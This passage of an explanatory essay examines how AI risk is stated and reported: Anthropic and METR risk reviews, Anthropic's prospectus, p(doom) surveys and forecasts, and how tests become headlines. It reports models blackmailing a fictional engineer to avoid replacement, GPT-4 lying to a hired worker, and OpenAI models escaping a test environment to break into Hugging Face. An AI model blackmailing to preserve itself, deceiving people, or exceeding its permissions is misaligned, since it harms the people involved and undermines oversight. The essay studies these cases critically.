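A similar gap between public and private accounts appeared in November over the worry that AI will speed up its own development by automating research. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this is a doubling of the earlier pace of progress. In public, it wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speedup factor just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

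The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not scientifically meaningful, but it determines whether a company has crossed its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. The public can't easily check either judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

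Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

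He is right that METR lacks authority, since it can criticise a report but cannot stop a release, but it has been more candid than he allows. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. A reviewer controlled by the company is unlikely to have written that, or to have used the phrase "far from adequate".

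### The prospectus

A prospectus describes the business, finances and investment risks of a company that wants to sell shares to the public. In the United States, the company files it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026.

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's key sentence in full. Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. The danger would be greatest if people misused or weaponised such systems or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy. ABC shortened this to a warning that Anthropic's "products" could pose an existential risk. But the sentence is about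 advanced systems that lack adequate safeguards, and Anthropic reports the concern without quite endorsing it.

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, a little over a quarter, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts 94 pages out of roughly 300. SpaceX, an Anthropic rival, used 38 of more than 250 pages for risk factors.

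Word counts are a better measure of length than page counts. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, more than four times as long as the one Meta published when it went public. However, the quantum-computing company Quantinuum wrote 50,400 words, so length alone is weak evidence of catastrophic danger. Most of Anthropic's risk factors are also ordinary business risks, such as staff leaving and computing contracts that require minimum payments even if customer demand is low.

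Lawyers have good reason to let such lists grow. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus misstated an important fact or left out one that it needed. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company spends almost nothing to disclose a risk whose omission could cost it billions. The SEC discourages generic warnings and asks for a short summary when the section exceeds 15 pages, but neither rule makes a long section expensive. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

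Extinction's presence on the list is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic thinks it likely. The filing's admissions about the past are more informative, because a company can get into legal trouble for describing something that has already happened as hypothetical. In 2021, for example, a federal appeals court revived a shareholder suit against Alphabet over its silence about a privacy flaw it had already discovered. This legal risk helps explain why Anthropic wrote that people "have been and may in the future again be" able to get round its safeguards, and why it disclosed the four cases of unauthorised access. It also told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The risk report lists much the same weakness among its limitations.

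Anthropic also warned that the cost of a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover. This matters to investors because an uninsured company might have to pay for the damage itself. But it is little evidence about the risk of extinction, since a disaster could bankrupt every insurer in the world and leave nearly everyone alive.

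Mills called these the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains instead that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company. Both readings are defensible, because the warning is extraordinary for a prospectus but mild compared with what Anthropic's staff had said the month before. A company selling shares has reasons both to mention extinction and to avoid dwelling on it, so the wording reveals little about why Anthropic warns the public.

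### Other companies and the international report

OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their safety documents on capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to such harm and "Critical" capability if it could create new ones. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

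The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a severe danger without extra protection. The company runs tests designed to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels. This provides a margin for error that depends on the quality of the tests.

These frameworks describe what a model could do and how the company would respond. Neither gives a probability of disaster, so a reader can't tell from them whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind thinks its models are more or less dangerous than Anthropic's. METR attempted a more direct comparison in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's permission or control.

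The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which was written without a product to defend, describes disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is and does not average their views into a single number. This is honest, but it gives a minister who wants to know whether to worry a range of opinions and no rule for choosing among them.

The table puts the five questions to each document.

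| Document | Which system? | Under what conditions? | What evidence? | What time span? | How uncertain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card | Claude Opus 4.8 | Those of the tests | Tests before release | At release, May 2026 | Makes a comparison with a more capable model |
| Anthropic's risk report | Mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2 | A model abuses its access in one of eight ways | Tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models | Models as of 15 July 2026 | "Low", without a percentage |
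| METR's October review | The same models | The same | Anthropic's internal report | The same date | Best guess is "low", with little confidence in the methods |
| Anthropic's prospectus | "Sufficiently advanced" AI | Poor safeguards, especially with misuse or high autonomy | Concerns inside and outside the company | None | "Could" |
| OpenAI's framework | Its frontier models | A model crosses a threshold without enough protection | Capability tests and expert judgement | None | May assume the worse answer as a precaution |
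| Google DeepMind's framework | Its frontier models | A model reaches a critical level without enough protection | Early-warning tests | None | Leaves a margin before the threshold |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | General-purpose AI as a class | A capable system tends to evade control and has the chance to | Research up to December 2025 | Current systems, with scenarios for later ones | Describes expert disagreement |

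The prospectus does about as badly as Coxon's post on these questions. It is clearer about conditions, but it gives no date or odds, and the evidence it offers is that people are worried. Legal liability made Anthropic careful about facts but did not make its forecast more exact.

### Do "low risk" and "could kill us all" contradict each other?

Taken at face value, Anthropic's rating and Coxon's statement do not contradict each other. Like Hubinger's two statements, they concern different systems, since Anthropic rated models that existed in July 2026 and Coxon meant superintelligence. Hubinger, one of two colleagues who reviewed the 2025 pilot report internally, gave his figure of more than 10% for a whole decade, and that risk need not be spread evenly over the ten years. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2029, for example, can believe that almost all of the danger comes after that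 date and very little in the months a risk report covers.

In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein describes the report as a warning that a model beyond human control could be perhaps two years away. Ten weeks later Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from its existing models as low.

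The two claims are closer than they sound, because they concern different dates. Ortutay reports that Amodei warned in September that AI could, within six to 12 months, be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. The early end of that range is March 2027, eight months after the date the risk report covers. A rating of "low" may be correct for the date it covers but out of date before the report after next.

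Present and future risk also overlap, because current models help build future ones. In its June report, Anthropic wrote that the rare misalignment in current models "could compound as the models build their successors" until people lose control. If catastrophe happens this way, it will have begun partly with the models Anthropic rated in August. The rating does account for models that corrupt their successors. But small, unintended errors could compound too, and Mowshowitz objects that the rating focuses on intentional harm and sets aside honest mistakes and sloppy code.

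METR accepted that the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and Coxon and Hubinger fear what will happen when models become capable enough.

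## What does a stated probability of doom measure?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. People who warn about AI in public more often give this percentage than rate the risk in words such as "low", as Anthropic does. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the disasters people have in mind vary, but generally include human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization. There is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

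*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports probabilities of doom ranging from 0% for LeCun to about 50% for Hinton and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, and almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI. The figures come from a list kept by PauseAI, a campaign group.

A list like this mixes answers to different questions. In 2023 Christiano published several estimates together. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity has somehow irreversibly messed up its future by then at 46%. The last estimate, which is the broadest, is the only one of the three close to 50%.

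Amodei's estimates define the event more vaguely than Musk's 20%, which referred to annihilation. In 2023 Amodei put the chance that something would go "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of human civilization at between 10% and 25%. In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". A permanent dictatorship maintained with AI would presumably count, though it would leave most people alive.

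Two people can also agree about the danger but quote different numbers. Suppose both think there is a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, and a 20% chance of disaster if someone does. One may report 20%, assuming superintelligence is built, while the other multiplies the two probabilities and reports 10%.

### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

The best-known survey figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 738 people in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues.

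Everyone received a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that someone would build it, then divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. The median was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, but the mean in 2022 was 14%.

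Each person also answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed only in the cause and the deadline.

| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Median, 2023 | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 5% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 10% | 51% |
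| "Future AI advances" | "Within the next 100 years" | 5% | 41% |

The second row makes little sense as a forecast. Losing control of AI is one of several ways AI could cause a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, people asked only about loss of control gave a higher median than people asked about all causes. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes an outcome easier to imagine.

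The reported figure also depends on whether a journalist uses the mean or the median, and either would be accurate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the question in the first row, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers.

Reports that describe the 5% as the chance of extinction omit the other outcome included in the question. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents assign to literal extinction. She adds that AI researchers seem, anecdotally, to worry more about other outcomes.

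A common objection is that worried people are more likely to answer such surveys. AI Impacts contacted roughly 20,000 researchers in 2023, and about 15% took part. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it paid people to respond. Its best evidence against a large bias is that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This makes it unlikely that committed campaigners produced the result, but it also means many answers came from people who had hardly considered the question.

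Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results of the 2024 survey were "coming soon". The 2023 answers predate the agents that escaped their restrictions in the summer of 2026, so they are more useful as history than as a guide to what researchers think now.

### Surveys that asked something else

University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of 3,718 answers named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, and another 4% named alignment and control. Karanam calls the result a corrective to media hype about extinction.

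Karanam's survey corrects the idea that AI researchers think about little besides extinction. But it does not conflict with the AI Impacts median, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Karanam's team asked researchers what was most on their minds and did not ask them to estimate a probability. The response rate also seems to have been low, since AI Impacts criticises what appears to be the same survey and puts its response rate at 4%.

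Other surveys asked people to agree or disagree with a statement. Grace and colleagues report that in 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. People who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 40% might both agree with that.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. About three quarters thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce AGI. This can be relevant to p(doom), because someone who expects AGI later has less reason to expect a disaster soon. But the respondents were judging only one route to AGI, not what would happen if researchers found another.

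Stated probabilities also depend on who is asked. Kestin and Soares put the first AI Impacts question to people attending a March 2026 talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. They asked the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Even before the talk, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. The added assumption may have raised the answers, as may the book's title, which presumably attracted people who were already worried.

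### Superforecasters and specialists

To get more careful answers, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which 169 people forecast dangers to humanity, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade each other. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics.

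The institute defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing this by 2100. The median AI expert said 3%, about eight times as much. For a catastrophe by 2100 in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median superforecaster said 2.13% and the median expert 12%. So a headline writer could report either 3% or 12% from the same experts, depending on whether the headline was about extinction or catastrophe.

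*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of debate, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

Nobody can reward a correct forecast of extinction, so the organisers scored people partly on how well they predicted other participants' forecasts. The people who did this best tended to give lower estimates of extinction. Those estimates could be more reliable, but the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small group who have often discussed forecasts together.

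The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their results on shorter-term questions don't settle it either. Both groups had underestimated AI progress.

In a follow-up survey, both superforecasters and experts gave a higher chance of extinction by 2100 when asked to assume AGI by 2070. The median among respondents rose from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for experts, although the earlier figures were for extinction caused by AI and the new question did not specify AI as the cause. Part of the original disagreement was therefore about whether anyone would build AGI in time, but most of it remained when both groups assumed AGI.

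The format of a question can affect answers more than its conditions do. In a related survey, members of the public who answered with a percentage gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

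AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results. A researcher who believes the chance is one in a million, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would presumably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a fair defence of the researchers' answers, but the public's two answers are so far apart that probably neither expressed a settled belief.

### What a headline leaves out of "10%"

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The figure was 2% if AI remained only a capable assistant.

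The probability depends on the date as well as the condition. In the rapid scenario, the experts gave 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. When the institute lowered the threshold to 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%. An article about "the risk of an AI disaster" could accurately quote any of these numbers.

Here are four figures that a headline could reduce to "about 10%".

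| Who gave it | What happens | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger (more than 10%) | AI kills all humans | Within ten years of September 2026 | None stated |
| Median researcher in Grace and colleagues (10%) | People can't control AI, causing extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | None stated |
| Median AI expert in Hadshar (12%) | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | None stated |
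| Median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel (10%) | AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |

Hubinger's claim is by far the most alarming of the four. The last two events could leave more than seven billion people alive, and the claims about them cover most of a century.

Readers can also easily confuse the share of researchers who report a risk with the probability those researchers assign to it. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. These figures show how common the worry is, but they do not mean that researchers put the chance at 50%, or even that they agree it is at least 10%, since the rest gave lower numbers.

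### How six steps produce 5%

Writing out the steps behind a probability at least lets readers see which steps they dispute. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this when he estimated the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI systems by 2070. He divided the estimate into six steps and gave each a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance of the whole sequence.

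| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI agents that are highly capable and can plan strategically | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
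| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought that four of the six steps were more likely than not, yet his estimate for all six together was only about 5%. Someone who put every step at 90% would get 0.9⁶, or about 53%, while someone who put every step at 50% would get 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. These two people differ by less than a factor of two at each step, but their final estimates differ by a factor of 34.

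Smaller disagreements also compound. If we raise each of Carlsmith's first five numbers by ten percentage points and leave the last unchanged, the final estimate is 12%. If we lower them by ten points, it is 1.8%. Few people could confidently defend choosing 40% over 50% for the third step, so the uncertainty range for this estimate should probably be at least as wide as about 2% to 12%.

The method can also make the final probability too low. People who estimate each step separately may forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. For example, if safe systems turn out to be much harder to build than dangerous ones, a dangerous one is more likely to end up in use, and someone who ignores this will multiply numbers that are too small. The sequence also covers only one route to disaster, and leaves out people who deliberately use AI to kill.

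Breaking a probability into steps doesn't necessarily add any evidence for it. *The Economics of p(doom)* splits the probability into four parts and chooses values for them that reproduce the totals experts had already announced. This shows what a person who says 50% might have to believe, but because the values were chosen to match the total, they can't be used to check whether 50% is right.

### Why experts disagree

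For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who worked or published in AI and received 111 answers, which formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought talk of catastrophe was overstated, and tended to believe that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. The other group expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

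The two camps overlapped. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a person can think that a 50% probability is absurdly high and that 2% is still worth worrying about.

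Field also found that the least worried people knew the least about the theory of AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. Field suggests that explaining these concepts would help. But the causation could easily run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The concepts also come from the worried camp's own literature, which sceptics may never have thought worth reading. The comparison between professions is especially weak because the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme in Cambridge.

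In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied arguments rather than questionnaire answers. They used several language models to extract 209 conclusions about existential risk, with the reasoning behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about what would happen next and what would cause it, and rarely about values or what AI could do at the time.

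LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treated extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about how fast AI abilities would arrive and whether people could recover from mistakes. LeCun expected people to have AI assistants that would block manipulation by other AIs, the way a spam filter blocks junk email, and countermeasures to keep pace with new dangers. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and argued that people would get no second chance after an existential failure.

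Disagreements of this kind should be easier to resolve than disagreements about values, because evidence bears on them, but the tournament is a reason for caution. New evidence about how quickly AI improves appears every month, while evidence about whether humanity could recover from losing control of a superintelligence may come too late to act on.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can use physics to estimate the risk from an asteroid. Human extinction from AI has no precedent, and nobody has a tested theory of how it would happen, so estimates of it rest on personal judgement. Forecasters can earn trust by being right about elections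 and wars, but that record is little evidence that they can distinguish a 1% chance of something unprecedented from a one-in-a-million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a better reason than someone's intuition.

They are right about the precision of the numbers. If changing a question's format can move the public's answer by a factor of 750,000, a law shouldn't depend on whether p(doom) is 4% or 6%.

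Grace replies that governments have to guess anyway. Rushing a technology depends on a guess about its dangers, just as regulating it does, and it seems better to hear the guesses of thousands of researchers than to rely on the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She does not claim that the forecasts are reliable. But whether the true median is 5% or 3%, the surveys show that some people who work on AI worry about extinction, contrary to what some had assumed.

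In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. An emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one could kill the patient. Similarly, Price thinks that people who want to set aside the risk of extinction should have to meet a much higher standard of proof than people who want to investigate it.

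He does not think the lack of good statistics changes this. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. There had been too few launches to measure the risk, but the engineers' rough judgement was still a reason to listen to them.

Price suggests the safety of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. Even the superforecasters' estimates exceed that limit. Their 0.38% by 2100 is 38,000 times higher, and their one in a million by 2030 is ten times higher. The comparison is loose because it isn't clear what would be equivalent to one flight, but no reasonable adjustment would make 0.38% look safe.

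One objection is that this reasoning would let anyone block anything by describing a terrible enough disaster, however unlikely, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor distrust those probabilities, so his answer will only persuade people who already give the experts' judgement some weight. I don't think that is much to ask when several of the field's leading scientists are worried, though a sceptic could fairly point out that LeCun, also a leading scientist, is not.

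Price's low bar for taking a risk seriously isn't enough to decide how much a government should spend on it, or whether to delay a technology that might also save lives. He and the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor disagree mainly about who should have to prove their case. Price would require proof from people who say the danger is negligible, while Narayanan and Kapoor would require it from governments that want to restrict AI. Requiring outside tests of new models could satisfy both sides, because the tests are worth doing whether the risk is 0.4% or 10%. A ban on superintelligence is much harder to justify without deciding whose estimate to believe.

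## How does a test result become a frightening headline?

Most people learn about AI risk from news stories about something a model did, such as blackmailing an engineer or breaking into another company, and never read a risk report or a survey of forecasters. These stories typically begin with an experiment. Researchers describe it in a paper, their employer summarises the paper in a post or press release, journalists write it up, and readers repeat what they remember. Details are lost at every stage, usually without anyone being dishonest.

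### Anthropic's blackmail tests, stage by stage

In spring 2025 Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an office assistant at an invented company and gave it emails to read. The emails revealed that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to expose the affair. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing its values.

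In June, Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several companies in similar scenarios. In one, an executive planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

The experiment had already left out most of what happens in a real office. The researchers gave the model little choice except to blackmail someone or fail. Anthropic acknowledged that real workplaces offer more options, and that putting the important facts so close together might have made blackmail an unusually obvious move. The experiment is a reasonable way to find out whether a model will ever blackmail someone, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen in real use.

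Researchers have to present some results first, and the others get less attention. The 96% blackmail rate for Opus 4 comes from one version of the scenario. In another version, the researchers asked the model to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it classified the situation as real, but in only 6.5% of those where it classified it as a test. Critics who dismissed the result as staged had a point, but the staging could have biased the rate in either direction, because it may have suppressed blackmail in some runs even though it provoked it in others.

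A company's post about a paper is even shorter, and qualifications are the easiest thing to cut. Anthropic kept an important one by saying that it had not seen this behaviour in real use of its models. That sentence was likely to be cut at the next stage because it reports that nothing happened.

TechCrunch's headline in May said that the model turned to blackmail "when engineers try to take it offline". The engineer, the affair and the company were all fictional, and no engineer had tried to take the model offline. The BBC's headline said that the model did this if told it would be removed, but didn't mention that this happened in a test. Both articles explained the set-up further down, but people who repeat a headline often haven't read that far, so they pass on the claim that an AI blackmailed its engineer.

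Later results also tend to be overlooked. Anthropic reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, have never resorted to blackmail in this test. Better training may have fixed the problem, or the models may behave well only because they recognise the test, which people had been discussing online for months before Haiku 4.5 came out. Either way, the 96% figure is out of date for current Claude models.

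### GPT-4 and the hired worker

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. One exercise required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted GPT-4 to reason in writing, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

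Overall, the test found that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown on its own, but the story that spread was about the model hiring a human and lying to him.

GPT-4 did lie about having bad eyesight, and apparently nobody had told it to. But the hiring was less impressive than it sounded, because GPT-4 could not use a web browser and a researcher carried out its instructions on the site. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who read the researchers' fuller account, pointed out that a human had also suggested using TaskRabbit.

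OpenAI's brief description in its system card omitted these details, so a journalist who relied on it could not have reported them. This omission mattered more than any later one. In the version the historian Yuval Noah Harari tells in his 2024 book *Nexus*, GPT-4 goes to TaskRabbit by itself.

The anecdote is decent evidence that a 2023 model could invent a lie when one was useful, but very poor evidence that it could have run the whole operation alone, which is what the researchers wanted to know.

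### The drone that killed nobody, even in simulation

The "rogue drone" story of June 2023 was not based on an experiment. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London, and the society published a summary. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the key passage on 1 June. The passage described "one simulated test" in which an AI drone had to find and destroy missile sites, with a human giving the final yes or no. According to the passage, training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, and it treated an operator who said no as an obstacle to its mission and attacked the operator.

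People widely shared a screenshot of the summary. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that by 2 June the society had added a notice saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. Navy Times (2023) reported a slightly different explanation from an Air Force spokesperson, who said that no such simulation had taken place and that Hamilton's comments were probably "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal". Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) put both the denial and the admission at the top of its story.

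The phrase "taken out of context" was unfair to the people who shared the passage, because the society's summary did describe a simulated test. The reporters who repeated it were mostly accurate about what the colonel had reportedly said. But they lacked any details that would have let them check his account, such as the name of the simulator, the number of runs, or how often the drone had behaved as intended.

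The correction came quickly but did not stop the story. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, examined an Instagram video posted on 2 June, the day of the denial. This version of the story left out the speaker and the missile sites, and added the claim that a drone in training "had a mind of its own".

Hamilton maintained that the scenario was possible, and he may be right. It describes the same problem as the racing agent that drove in circles collecting points. Although a thought experiment can explain such a danger clearly, it provides no evidence of how likely the danger is, because the person who invents the scenario also chooses its outcome.

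### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 something frightening did happen during a test, and the headlines were broadly right about it.

To measure the most its models could do in cybersecurity, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left out the filters that normally block high-risk activity. A set of safeguards for models that work over long periods was also switched off (OpenAI, 2026). The test took place in a closed environment without direct internet access, but two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype, found a way out. They worked out that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them.

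Unlike the drone story, this one had a victim, Hugging Face, that could confirm it. The company had detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it the week before, without yet knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI later found that its models had also used a small number of accounts on other services.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) correctly reported the central facts, that the models escaped and that no human directed the attack. But it didn't mention that OpenAI had reduced safeguards. It also reported that OpenAI had called this the first known autonomous AI cyberattack, when the company's statement called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". The closest phrase, "possibly the first of its kind", came from Hugging Face's chief executive, so the article dropped the "possibly" and attributed the claim to the wrong company. Axios' *OpenAI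 says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) was hardly longer and did mention the reduced safeguards, so lack of space probably doesn't explain why ABC left them out.

The missing detail matters because the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol had more protections. The incident doesn't show that the chatbot on people's phones was about to attack somebody. The detail is only partly reassuring, though, because OpenAI had turned down the refusals and filters on purpose but had meant the closed environment to contain the models, and they got out.

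*OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026) uses the word "rogue", which OpenAI's statement did not. Dubach objects to the word in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents over roughly four and a half days, but he argues that this number does not make an AI rogue. He wants to separate what the models did from what the system around them allowed. This distinction is useful, although "rogue" seems fair if it means only that the models acted outside their permission. If it means that they had turned against their makers, the evidence suggests otherwise, since OpenAI found them "hyperfocused" on passing its test.

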